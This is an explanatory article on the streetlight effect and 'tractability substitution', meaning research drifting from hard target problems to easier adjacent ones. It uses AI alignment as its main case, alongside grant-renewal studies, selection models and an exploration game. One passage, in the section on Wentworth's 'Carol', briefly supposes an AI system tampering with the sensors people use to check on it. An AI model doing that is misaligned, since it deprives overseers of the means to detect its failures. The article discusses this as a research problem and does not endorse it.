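# Why goal-directed research drifts toward tractable problems: the streetlight effect and how to detect it in AI alignment

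## What are the streetlight effect and tractability substitution?

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where searching is easiest, even when the answer is more likely to be somewhere else. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp. Writers on scientific method apply the term to researchers who study what they can easily measure, or work on problems they can easily solve, instead of the question that matters.

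Tractability substitution is a narrower idea that applies to research programmes with a practical goal. Researchers set out to solve one hard problem, find that a neighbouring problem gives results sooner, and over some years move most of their work there. They still describe the programme by its original goal, and they credit the new work with more progress toward that goal than it delivers.

Some AI alignment researchers believe that this has happened to their field. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, describes the aim for superintelligent systems (those far beyond human ability) as AI that shares human values or obeys human instructions.

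### The joke and its history

In the usual telling, a policeman finds a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight. They search together for a few minutes, and then the policeman asks the drunk whether he is sure he lost them there. The drunk says he lost them in the park, but he is looking here because this is where the light is.

O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the streetlight story to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. In that version, a man has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue but looks for it in Copley Square because the light is better there. In a 1932 issue of the scout magazine Boys' Life, a Mr Snoop looks for a five-dollar bill. Neither man has been drinking, and O'Toole guessed that later tellers added the drink to explain why anyone would behave this way.

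A similar story is told about Nasreddin, a comic sage of Islamic folklore. In *The Lost Key of Nasruddin* (2020), which follows a version by Idries Shah, a writer on Sufism, he drops his key in the basement and looks for it in the yard. His wife helps him search for some time before she asks where he dropped it. John Q (2007), in *Origins of the lamppost joke*, considered the Nasreddin tale an early form of the joke, which is commonly told about economists. The tale may well be older than the Boston version, but these texts are modern, and O'Toole, who quotes another from a 1989 collection, cautions that Nasreddin stories seem to have changed over time. One of John Q's commenters was fairly sure that a Syriac joke book from about 1300 also contains the tale, but cited no passage.

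In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the joke to scientific method. He called it the principle of the drunkard's search and said that it spoiled much of the effort in behavioural science. He saw the same problem in logical positivism, the school he had trained in, which analysed science through formal logic. He thought it had drifted a long way from what scientists do. Its members debated sentences such as "all crows are black", which were easy to analyse with formal logic.

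*Looking under the lamppost* (The Universe of Disco, 2023) distinguishes two situations in which people use the joke. Looking under the lamp is self-deception if you know you dropped your wallet in the dark alley, but it is a good way to start if you have no idea where you dropped it, as long as you are prepared to try the alley afterwards. Researchers starting on a hard problem are usually closer to the second situation, so the joke alone proves little against them. One also has to check whether they ever move on from the tractable problems to the harder ones.

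### Freedman's streetlight effect

The journalist David Freedman popularised the name "streetlight effect" in 2010, in his book *Wrong* and the Discover article *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*. He argues that many scientists, possibly most, spend their careers looking where the light is better. They often cannot cleanly measure what matters, so they measure something else and hope it turns out to be relevant.

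Research on vitamin D and cancer is one of his examples. To find out whether supplements prevent cancer, researchers would have to track pill intake, blood levels and cancer cases in a large population, which takes years to plan and a decade or more to carry out. Many used quicker methods instead. Some measured blood levels and ignored supplements, some asked people how many pills they took and ignored blood levels, and at least one widely reported study estimated blood levels from how sunny it was where people lived. Several well-publicised studies found that the vitamin cut the risk of some cancers by as much as 75 percent, while several others found no effect.

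Freedman gives no count to support "possibly most", and he includes a very wide range of cases. He counts astronomers, who infer a star's temperature from its light. But they have no way to measure it directly, so they aren't neglecting a better method. Most of his cases also concern the choice of measurement within a study, where researchers study the right problem but measure the wrong thing. He does not think these researchers are careless, and he ranks journals' preference for exciting results as a bigger source of error than bad measurement.

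Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, a chapter on medical research, extends the idea from measurements to the direction of research. Khurana says easy observation appeals to researchers because it is low-risk, but warns that in the long run it can slow medical progress by leading them in unfruitful directions. The chapter also interprets the streetlight more literally, as the laboratories and equipment that some research requires. On that reading, where researchers can look depends partly on which facilities someone chose to fund.

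### Kuhn on puzzles

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had already described how scientists choose problems in *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "paradigm" for the model achievements that a scientific community learns from and works by, and "normal science" for the research people do while they take a paradigm for granted. He compared this research to solving puzzles, which must have an assured solution but need not have an important answer. In his view, a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes is not a puzzle in the usual sense, because it would probably defeat even the cleverest person and so cannot test anyone's skill. He wrote that finding a cure for cancer and achieving a lasting peace are often not puzzles either, largely because they may have no solution.

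A paradigm gives a scientific community a way to choose problems it can assume are soluble, and the community largely accepts only those problems as scientific. A paradigm can even "insulate the community from those socially important problems" that do not fit the form of a puzzle, because scientists cannot state them with the concepts and instruments they have.

Kuhn did not criticize this. He thought it was one reason normal science seems to advance so fast, because scientists concentrate on problems that only a lack of ingenuity could keep them from solving. He also said that people may enter science to be useful, but are almost never doing anything useful in that sense while they work on a normal research problem. They do it for the chance to solve a puzzle that nobody has solved before, or solved so well.

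This can work well for a discipline, since nobody has promised the public a particular result, but it looks worse to someone who has paid for a cure. A discipline also has a protection that a practical programme may lack, because a puzzle comes with rules about what counts as solving it. In Kuhn's example, eighteenth-century scientists kept failing to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravitation at small distances, but Kuhn thought this would have defined a new puzzle and left the old one unsolved. Scientists kept the law, and in 1750 one of them found how to apply it. Everyone involved could see that changing the law would change the question, but such a change is much easier to miss in a programme whose goal is "cure cancer" or "make AI safe".

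### The terms, in an invented programme

Mission research is research funded to reach a stated practical goal rather than to advance a discipline. For example, a mountain province might set up a ten-year programme to warn villages an hour before a landslide, so people have time to leave.

The target problem is the one that must be solved for the mission to succeed. Here, that means using measurements from a slope to tell whether it is about to give way. Few slopes have instruments on them when they fail, so a team may wait years for a single landslide to test its method on.

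An adjacent problem is similar to the target problem in subject or method, but it is easier to get results on. Mapping old landslides from satellite images is an example. The province has thousands of landslide scars and plenty of images, so a team that writes software to find the scars can report an accuracy score within weeks.

Tractability is how much progress on a problem a given amount of extra effort would produce, such as one more team or another million in funding. The term is common in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources, and EA Forum's *Tractability* defines it in much the same way. One more team on mapping finishes another valley in a season, while one more team on warning may have nothing to show after three years. Tractability doesn't measure whether the map is worth having, so the EA Forum entry lists importance as a separate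 factor.

Visible output means the papers, demonstrations, scores and tools that funders and employers can see and reward. The mapping teams produce many of these. A warning team that has ruled out four methods has learned something but has little to put in an annual report. Even people who look for work with little visible output tend to miss it. Arb Research tried to include early-stage, hard-to-describe work in a survey of AI safety research, but says it mostly captured work that one can already write a paper about.

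Transfer is the share of progress on an adjacent problem that also counts as progress on the target problem. For example, a map of old landslide scars shows which slopes are prone to slide, which helps in placing sensors for a warning system, but it doesn't show when they will slide. If one in ten steps of progress on mapping is also a step toward the warning system, transfer is 10 percent.

### Three conditions

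Say the province starts with eight teams on warning and two on mapping, and by the sixth year has one on warning and nine on mapping. So far this is only a shift of effort. It is tractability substitution if three things are true of it:

1. The stated goal is unchanged. The province still budgets for the programme as landslide warning.
2. Effort moved because the adjacent problem yields results. The mapping teams had papers and renewed grants, the warning teams had neither, and people drifted from one to the other.
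3. The adjacent work contributes less to the goal than its backers claim. The annual report presents the maps as half of a warning system, when transfer is 10 percent.

Without the first condition, the programme has openly changed its mission. For example, the province might announce in the fourth year that the programme will now make hazard maps for planners. Villagers may resent that, but they can judge the programme by its new goal, and someone else can see that nobody is working on the warning problem and take it up.

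Suppose instead that the teams moved because a flood swept away the slope sensors, or because a new law required a hazard map of every valley. The staffing table would look the same, but the prospect of visible results would have played no part in the move. The remedy would also differ. New sensors would bring the teams back after a flood, but not if they had left for more visible output, because mapping would still be better for their careers.

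The last condition keeps the term from covering ordinary good practice. For example, the province may have 4,000 slopes but only enough sensors for 60. Nobody can start on a warning system until the 60 most dangerous slopes have been identified from the maps, and the maps are described in the annual report as being only for this purpose. In that case, having nine teams map slopes for a few years is a sound intermediate step, even if the work is easy.

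This condition compares the work with the claims people make for it, not with what else the teams could have done. A programme may oversell its maps and still be right to make them if the warning teams would have made no progress, so the label does not settle whether the shift was a mistake. The condition can also be met without anyone lying, since the people who write the annual report may believe it. It is the hardest of the three conditions to check. Anyone can read the stated goal in the programme's documents and ask people why they moved, but people may not know how much the maps help with warnings until someone has built a working warning system.

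The drunk in the joke looks under the lamp for a bad reason, but he is not an example of tractability substitution, because when the policeman asks, he admits at once that the keys are in the park. He would be an example if he answered that the keys might well be under the lamp, or that practice there would help him search the park later.

### What other writers call it

"Tractability substitution" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Social scientists have older terms for related problems. These include goal displacement, in which a means such as following rules becomes an end in itself, and Campbell's law, the principle that indicators become less reliable when people use them to make decisions. Writers on AI forums use the term "streetlighting".

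*The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, opens with the story of the drunk and the policeman. Wentworth uses "streetlighting" to mean working on easy problems instead of the ones that are plausibly the bottlenecks to human survival. He mostly assumes that the field does this and focuses on why it happens and what to do about it.

Wentworth's term is broader than tractability substitution. It also covers a researcher who says openly that she has simplified the problem and hopes for some useful marginal progress. Under the three conditions, her work could be part of a case of substitution only if that progress falls short of what she or her backers claim for it. Wentworth expects most people in the field to have some explanation for why their own work is not under the streetlight, or why the streetlight is the right place to work. Many of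 those explanations are claims about transfer, which would have to be checked for each project.

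## How does a programme slide toward problems that yield results?

A programme can drift away from its target problem without anyone deciding to abandon it, as teams report results, funders renew grants, and new people replace those who leave. The invented landslide programme might drift like this.

After two years the grants come up for renewal, and only the mapping teams have much to show. The official in charge can't easily tell a warning team that failed for good reasons from one that wasted its time, so she judges by visible results and renews more of the mapping grants. Some of the warning researchers who lose their funding join a mapping team, and others leave the programme. The people who remain train the students and choose whom to hire, so most newcomers learn mapping. Meanwhile, the mapping teams have labelled thousands of images, released their software and agreed on a standard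 test, so a new student can get a result within weeks. Nobody has built anything like that for warning. After all this, someone has to explain in the annual report how the maps relate to warnings.

These steps reinforce one another. Better mapping software widens the gap in output, which skews the next round of renewals further. Because the justification comes last, it may be true without being the reason the teams moved.

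### Alice leaves and Bob stays

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth attributes the drift mainly to selection. He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge.

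A few months later, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. If she had stayed, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed that she had no results and stopped funding her. Bob has some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and his funders keep funding him. They can easily see that he has made progress on something, but they can hardly measure how much it helps humanity survive.

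Wentworth doubts that Bob has helped with any real bottleneck, but he points out that selection would favour easy work whether or not it was the right work. So Bob's staying in the field is poor evidence that his problem matters, though the model can't prove that he is wasting his time. When Alice leaves, the field may also lose what she learned about why her problem is hard.

Employers can select among ideas in the same way. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to build very capable AI and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser's view of the risks implies that the company must stop racing. The company instead adopts another adviser's view, which can be reconciled with racing if interpreted loosely.

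### How fast selection can work

Here is an invented example of how quickly a field could change in this way. Suppose 100 researchers start evenly split between the target problem and an adjacent one. In each funding round, 10 percent of those on the target problem and 70 percent of those on the adjacent one produce visible results. Everyone with results stays, and half of the rest leave.

On the target problem, the 5 of 50 researchers who have output stay, as do half of the other 45, so an average of 27.5 (55 percent) remain. On the adjacent problem, the 35 who have output stay, as do half of the other 15, so an average of 42.5 (85 percent) remain. Newcomers then fill the 30 empty places, splitting between the two problems in the same proportion as the researchers who remain.

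Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of target to adjacent researchers by 55/85, or about 0.65. After *n* rounds the ratio is (55/85)ⁿ, which gives these shares:

| Rounds completed | Share of the field on the target problem |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 10% |

With three-year grants, the target problem's share of the field would fall from half to a tenth in fifteen years, even though nobody in the example switches problems or changes their mind about which one matters.

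Recruitment alone would not easily fix this. Even if half of newcomers started on the target problem regardless of the current mix, its share would fall and settle at 25 percent. Keeping it at 50 percent would require three-quarters of newcomers to start there. The funder could instead be more patient with teams on the target problem. If one in six of those teams without output left, instead of one in two, retention would be 85 percent on both problems and the split would stay the same.

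The example treats all output as equal, but a breakthrough on a hard problem usually earns far more credit than a routine paper. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulates what happens when breakthroughs earn more. The model has 100 laboratories, about half of them conservative and half risk-taking. A conservative lab succeeds 80 percent of the time and earns one unit of credit per success. A risk-taking lab succeeds much less often, and many never succeed, but a success earns between 2 and 20 units. In each round, the oldest lab in a random sample closes, and a student from the lab with the most credit in another sample founds a new lab of the same type.

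Risk-taking labs survived selection better than one might expect. In one set of runs, risk-taking and conservative labs took over equally often when a risky success earned 10 units, although the risk-takers then averaged only about 0.5 units a round, against 0.8 for the conservative labs. A few lucky risk-takers had collected more credit than anyone else, and their students filled the field. Stiffer competition for places made this more likely, because only the top labs could then place students.

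Risk-takers' advantage shrank when they could not pass on their success. Someone who documents salamanders can teach a student to do the same, but a student of Einstein may not repeat his successes. With a payoff of 7 units, conservative labs tended to win if the students of risk-takers started with a success rate of their own.

O'Connor presents the model as an account of how a field could become conservative, not as a measurement of any real field, and the 10-and-70-percent example should be read the same way. Unlike that simpler example, the simulation shows that selection can favour the hard problem if a few people succeed at it spectacularly and can teach others to do the same. This is little help when nobody has yet succeeded at the target problem.

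### Carol flinches

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he sees newcomers turn to easy problems of their own accord. His third character, Carol, who is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Some failures would then be undetectable, and nobody could learn from them. She wonders whether one could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but within seconds she sees that she has no idea where to start and turns back to something easier.

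In this model, Carol flinches away from the hard problem before she has a reason to. She may then add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that the easier version will still be useful at the margin, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then help solve the harder problem. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers whether her work brings anyone closer to aligning superintelligence, because the people around her act as if it does.

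Any of Carol's reasons could also be a good one. Wentworth says the details hardly matter, since someone who is flinching will find another reason if you argue them out of the first. This makes his model hard to test, because an outsider can't easily tell a sound reason from a rationalisation. He admits that he is speculating about what goes on in other people's heads, and one later reviewer of the post called this "armchair psychologizing". As a remedy, he would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, because he thinks they can see a foothold on hard problems and so have nothing to flinch from. He bases this on people he met at a theory conference, who seemed to see such footholds.

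Psychologists have studied something similar on a much smaller scale. In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), Kahneman and Frederick proposed that people who have to judge something difficult, the target attribute, often judge a related thing that comes to mind more readily. They called this attribute substitution. For example, a person asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may in effect report how easily she can think of some that did.

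One of their examples is a 1988 study in which Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. Apparently the students still had their love lives in mind and used them to judge their lives as a whole. People who do this understand the question but don't notice that they have answered a different one.

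*Sample Interesting First* (Gavenčiak, 2025), a short essay on finding projects, applies the idea to research. People want a project that is both interesting and tractable, but most don't know how to search for both at once. So they ask only what would be tractable, often without noticing that they have stopped looking for what is interesting. Gavenčiak advises looking for interesting ideas first and then checking whether they are tractable, partly because you can usually scale down an ambitious idea, but it is much harder to make a dull one interesting. He says he has seen researchers make the mistake of starting with tractability countless times, and has made it himself, but he offers no data.

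Attribute substitution only partly fits Carol, because it goes unnoticed, whereas she does notice the hard question, if only for a few seconds. It fits her better later, when she has stopped asking whether her work helps and relies on her friends' approval instead. Also, a survey answer takes seconds, while a research project takes years and has colleagues and reviewers who could point out the switch. The experiments make it plausible that researchers swap questions without noticing, but they don't show how often anyone chooses a research problem that way.

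### Does safe research pay better?

If researchers drift toward work that reliably produces results, most published science should be cautious. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) looked for this in biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*. They took 6.46 million abstracts from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database, and linked any two chemicals that appeared in the same article. They could then tell whether an article repeated a known link, made a new one between known chemicals, or introduced a chemical that nobody had studied before.

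Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of the links between chemicals were repeats, 12.4 percent were new but joined known chemicals, and 1.8 percent involved a new chemical. This mix hardly changed, even though unexplored links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008. Many unexplored links are surely worthless, but Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists were not taking full advantage of the rest.

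Foster and colleagues also found that articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. To match the average citations of a repeat project, a project seeking a new link has to succeed at least 76 percent as often (8.38/11.00), and one with a new chemical at least 65 percent as often (8.38/12.90). They thought it unlikely that risky projects do that well, and concluded that a scientist who only wanted citations would choose safer projects.

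That conclusion is partly a guess, because failed projects usually produce no article, so the researchers could not measure failure rates. For the same reason, the 85.8 percent figure overstates the share of attempted research that is cautious. But the gap in success rates in the numerical example above is much wider than any of these break-even points. If 10 percent of target projects and 70 percent of adjacent ones succeed, a paper on the target problem needs seven times the citations to compensate, or about 59 compared with 8.38 for a paper on an adjacent problem.

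Foster and colleagues also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes had made new links and introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists. They suggest that scientists take as many risks as they do because they hope for such recognition. These findings don't measure how far a project is from a practical goal. A cure may require repeating a known link, and a new chemical may be irrelevant to it. Most research on scientific risk-taking has the same limit. It can show that funding and careers reward some kinds of work over others, but not that the rewarded work fails to serve the goal.

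### Renewal and the time it takes to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a grant covering three projects. The reviewers liked two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if he didn't have strong data in time. The method worked, and when he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice. He later shared a Nobel prize for the work. We rarely hear from scientists who took the same risk and lost their grants, so judging how such gambles usually turn out requires data on many scientists.

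Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2015, of which about 45 percent led to a renewal. They measured risk by how widely the citations of a grant's papers varied, how far the papers displaced earlier work, and how far the scientist had moved from her own previous topics and from those of her peers. On all four measures, the riskiest tenth of grants had a lower renewal rate than the safest tenth, by between 4.0 and 11.1 percentage points. The gap tended to be larger for new investigators. Even scientists who had told the NIH in advance that they would change direction, and then did so, had lower renewal rates.

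This is the most direct evidence for the renewal step, though it has two weaknesses. Azoulay and Greenblatt call their results correlations, since weaker scientists might also produce more erratic work. They also left out grants that produced no papers, because most of their measures require papers. Those grants are the closest match to a warning team with nothing to show. Among the rest, grants that won renewal had produced an average of 8.1 papers, compared with 7.0 for those that did not. Grants that used new combinations of topics did better at renewal, so NIH reviewers seem to welcome novelty as long as the results are steady.

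One experiment supports the idea that reviewers weigh risk heavily. In *Peer review* (2022), scientists scored proposals based on mock reviewers' comments, and a proposal's risks predicted its score more strongly than its strengths did.

If the need for renewal pushes scientists toward safe work, more patient funders should get bolder work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested this by comparing funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, with grants from the NIH. The institute typically appoints scientists for five years and lets them change projects freely. It usually renews them at least once, and it funds those it drops for two more years. A typical NIH grant lasted three years and paid for a specific project with agreed deliverables. The paper also checked that the institute was as patient as it claimed, and found that a scientist's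 achievements did not significantly affect the first renewal but did affect the second.

"Incentives and Creativity" followed 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended mainly on the NIH. Removing people with no close counterpart in the other group left 69 Hughes investigators and 348 prize winners. The study then weighted the prize winners to resemble the Hughes investigators and compared how each group's output changed.

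By this estimate, a Hughes appointment led a scientist to publish 39 percent more papers, and 97 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. The Hughes scientists also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before the appointment. The topics of their later papers overlapped about 10 percent less with those of their earlier ones. When they also applied to the NIH, its reviewers gave their proposals worse scores, although the scientists may have put less work into those proposals.

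The flops are the best sign that these scientists were taking more risks, because a funder that had simply picked rising stars would not expect more flops. For the first three years the two groups did about equally well, and the Hughes scientists did better only after four or five, so a funder that judged them after three years would have seen no benefit.

But the institute did not choose its investigators at random, and its panels may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. It also gave them more money than the NIH-funded scientists received, and they published no more papers per dollar. All of these scientists were exceptional to begin with, so the results may not carry over to ordinary researchers.

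Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, doubt that the terms of a grant change behaviour much. They asked a national sample of US professors how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure. Realistic changes in the terms shifted the share choosing any given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Myers and Tham concluded that grant design affects who seeks the money more than what people do once they have it. The grants were hypothetical, though, and the Hughes programme differs from the NIH in much more than grant length. If Myers and Tham are right, a programme could still slide, mostly through changes in who joins and leaves, as in the numerical example.

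Job security seems to affect what people study. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 US academics before and after they got tenure. Their output typically rose steeply and peaked the year before tenure. In the five years after, about two-thirds took up at least one new topic, and their work became more novel, though fewer of their papers were among the most cited. This suggests that researchers hold some projects back while others are judging them. The pressure before tenure may also have brought out some of their best work. Since everyone in the sample got tenure, the results can't show what kind of research people who missed it were doing.

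### Students, tools and reasons

There is much less evidence for the later steps. O'Connor assumes that students take after their supervisors, which is reasonable, but the simulation can't confirm it. Tripodi and colleagues found that nearly everyone kept at least one of their old topics after tenure, so what people learn early probably stays with them. But that doesn't show that newcomers copy a field's mix of problems, as the numerical example assumes.

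Some testimony about tools and datasets comes from software engineering. Prechelt (2019), in *Does ICSE Accept the Right Contributions?*, asked 26 senior researchers whether the papers at their field's leading conference matched what was important. About three-quarters were not entirely happy. One said that there was "a lot of research under the lamppost". Several named studies that mine software repositories, the stored records of programming projects, as an example of easy work. Another recalled that research on software architecture, the overall design of large programs, had been exciting twenty years earlier but got harder to do as the field put more emphasis on evaluation, and that people moved to testing and program analysis, where evaluation is easy.

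Stricter evaluation may still have been an improvement. One of the critics welcomed the field's move toward things it can quantify but wondered whether it had gone too far. These are opinions, and Prechelt did not count papers to check whether topics had shifted. They also don't show that career pressure caused any shift, since readily available shared data can draw researchers to the same problems even when nobody is under pressure to publish.

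The last step, in which people justify the adjacent work by the mission, is conjecture. Wentworth describes it from his own impressions, and none of the larger studies looked at how researchers explain the purpose of their work. Testing it in the landslide programme would require finding out whether the argument that maps would lead to warnings came before the money went to mapping or only afterwards.

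## Can it happen when everyone is rational and the data are correct?

In the landslide programme, researchers leave the target problem because funders and employers reward visible output elsewhere. But researchers can also crowd onto a second-best project when nobody rewards the wrong thing and everything they know is true. The economists Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) modelled this in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, tested the model on paid volunteers, and then looked for the same pattern in forty years of research on disease genes. A June 2025 revision added a new experiment.

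### Five people, five projects

In the model, several people choose among projects, each with a low, medium or high value (L, M or H). Everyone knows the odds of each value but not the value of any particular project, and there are at least as many people as projects.

The game has two periods. In each, people take turns choosing a project and can see earlier choices. Once everyone has chosen, they all learn the value of every chosen project, and each person receives the value of her own. In the second period, they can choose a project whose value they now know or try a new one. If several people choose the same project, each receives its full value. A person who tries an unknown project therefore gives up the value she would have received from a known one, while everyone can use what she finds.

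One of the paper's examples has five people and five projects. Each project is worth 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1, or 15 with probability 0.2, so an untried project is worth 3.6 on average.

If nobody knows anything about the projects, they all look alike, so a person loses nothing by choosing one that nobody else has taken. She even gains, because the group will have more known projects to choose from in the second period. People therefore spread out over all five projects. The chance that at least one is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, and everyone moves to the best one in the second period. Together they can expect to earn about 73.

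Now suppose a public database correctly lists one project as worth 6. Anyone who takes it twice earns 12. Someone who explores alone expects 3.6 in the first period. In the second, she gets 15 with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes the 6, for an expected 7.8. Her expected total is 11.4, which is less than 12, so she takes the 6 both times. The others reason the same way, so nobody explores and the group earns 60.

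She gains 0.6 by playing safe, but the others lose much more. If she had explored, each of the other four would have had a 20 percent chance of moving from 6 to 15 in the second period, an expected gain of 1.8 each, or 7.2 in all. If four people had explored, one on each unknown project, the expected total would have been about 77. But each person would rather do what economists call free-riding and leave the exploring to the others, who might find the 15 without her.

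| What the group knows at the start | What people do | Chance of finding a 15 | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Try all five projects | 67% | 73 |
| One project is worth 0 | Try the other four | 59% | 67 |
| One project is worth 6 | All take the 6 | 0% | 60 |
| One project is worth 6, but four people explore anyway | Try the other four | 59% | 77 |
| One project is worth 15 | All take the 15 | 100% | 150 |

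A group that knows one project is worthless can expect to earn more than a group that knows one is worth 6, even though the first group has worse projects to choose from. The gap between 73 and 60 understates the harm, because the 73 averages over all possible sets of projects, including many with no 6 among them. If one project is worth 6 and nobody knows it, five people who spread out can expect to earn about 77, so telling them about it lowers their expected earnings by about 17.

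*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a related kind of model, which Kevin Zollman introduced to the philosophy of science in 2007. In these models, scientists choose between two methods, one of which succeeds slightly more often, and share their results. Because success depends on chance, a run of bad luck can lead a whole community to abandon the better method. In the model of Hoelzemann and colleagues, nobody is unlucky or misinformed in this way, since the project listed at 6 really is worth 6.

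### When good news does harm

Revealing a medium-value project hurts the group only under two conditions. Let *E* be the average value of an untried project and *p* the chance that a project has high value.

1. The known project is good enough that nobody wants to explore: M − *E* > *p*(H − M). The left side is what an explorer gives up in the first period, and the right side is what she can expect to gain in the second. In the example, 2.4 is more than 1.8.
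2. The group would have done better knowing nothing: *E* + *B* > 2M, where *B* is the expected value of the best project. In the example, each person expects 3.6 + 11.04 = 14.64 without information, and gets 12 with it.

With *A* projects, and *q* for the chance that a project is low, *B* is

(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴬ)H + ((1 − *p*)ᴬ − *q*ᴬ)M + *q*ᴬL.

If the rest of the example stays the same, both conditions hold when the medium project is worth between about 5.5 and 7.5. Below that range, somebody will explore. Above it, the medium project is valuable enough that the group is better off knowing about it.

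The values must also be moderately skewed, with many poor projects and a few excellent ones. If they were symmetric around M, an untried project would be worth M on average, so people would give up nothing on average by exploring. People explore for their own benefit if excellent projects are very common, and exploring isn't worthwhile even for the group if they are very rare. With the chance of a 6 fixed at 0.1, revealing a 6 does harm only if between about 14 and 22 percent of projects are worth 15.

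Free-riding is a problem in a wider range of cases. When 10 percent of projects are worth 15, for instance, one explorer would still raise the group's total but do worse herself. In that case, though, the group does better knowing about the project worth 6 than knowing nothing, so publishing the information is right even though people then explore too little.

A longer game can also encourage exploration. If the example had a third period, a lone explorer could expect to gain 1.8 in each of the two later periods, or 3.6 in total, against the same loss of 2.4, so at least one person would explore. Hoelzemann and colleagues leave longer games to future work, but this example suggests that longer-term funding could encourage exploration even among researchers who don't fear for their careers, because they would have more time to use what they found.

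### Rubies and diamonds

In December 2024, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran the game online with 180 people from the volunteer pool of a Vienna laboratory. In each round, groups of five chose among five mountains, each hiding a gem. Each mountain had a 60 percent chance of hiding a topaz, the least valuable gem, and a 20 percent chance each for a ruby or a diamond. In one version the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11. Sometimes the players could see what was behind one mountain before they started.

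Each person played 20 rounds, which made 720 group rounds. The main comparison uses the 480 rounds, played by 120 people, in which any number of players could share a mountain at full value. Groups that saw a ruby at the start earned about 5 percent less than groups that saw nothing, and the share of hidden mountains they explored was 38.6 percentage points lower. In the 364 rounds with at least one diamond, groups that saw nothing always found one, while groups that saw a ruby were 56 percentage points less likely to do so. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference.

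Earnings fell much less than discoveries because a ruby is still a decent prize. Groups that saw a ruby earned more than the uninformed groups in the first period and less in the second. Anyone who had stopped the game after the first period would have concluded that the information helped.

People explored more than the model predicts. In theory, nobody should keep looking after seeing a ruby, but these groups still tried about 45 percent of the other mountains. The least risk-averse players were the most willing to pass up the ruby. Players were about as likely to explore in late rounds as in early ones, so experience seems to have changed little.

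An earlier experiment had a similar result under conditions that should have made exploring more tempting. In the first version of the paper, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2022) ran 800 rounds with 200 students in Toronto. The players knew that every round had three topazes, one ruby and one diamond, so anyone who saw the ruby could be certain that one of the other four mountains hid the diamond. Their groups still missed the diamond about half the time, and individual earnings fell by 12 percent.

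### Competition

The effect depends on people being able to share a good project. If only the first three people to choose it get paid, the other two have to look elsewhere. In the numerical example, this would raise the chance of finding a 15 from zero to 36 percent. If only one person can profit from each project, revealing the 6 no longer discourages anyone else from exploring.

The Vienna experiment tested both limits. When three players could profit from a mountain, seeing a ruby no longer reduced earnings significantly, but it still cut exploration by about 20 points and discoveries by 24.5 points, though the estimate for discoveries is only weakly significant. When only one player could profit, seeing a ruby had no effect on exploration or discoveries. Each limit was tested in only 120 rounds with 30 players, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

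Science is probably closer to the version where everyone can share. Hill and Stein, cited by Hoelzemann and colleagues, found that projects beaten to a result still receive about 79 percent as many citations as those that reach it first. A researcher who joins a crowded topic can therefore still get most of the credit.

### Genes for disease

Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the effect in the search for genes that cause disease. Humans have more than 19,000 protein-coding genes, and one that drives a disease may be a good drug target. Other researchers had noticed that most work concentrates on a small share of these genes.

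Two inherited conditions illustrate the idea. People with Tangier disease have extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, which drew attention away from other candidates. Scientists did not identify the true cause, mutations in ABCA1, until 1999. Early research on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene, APC, in 1991. A similar number of papers had been published on each disease.

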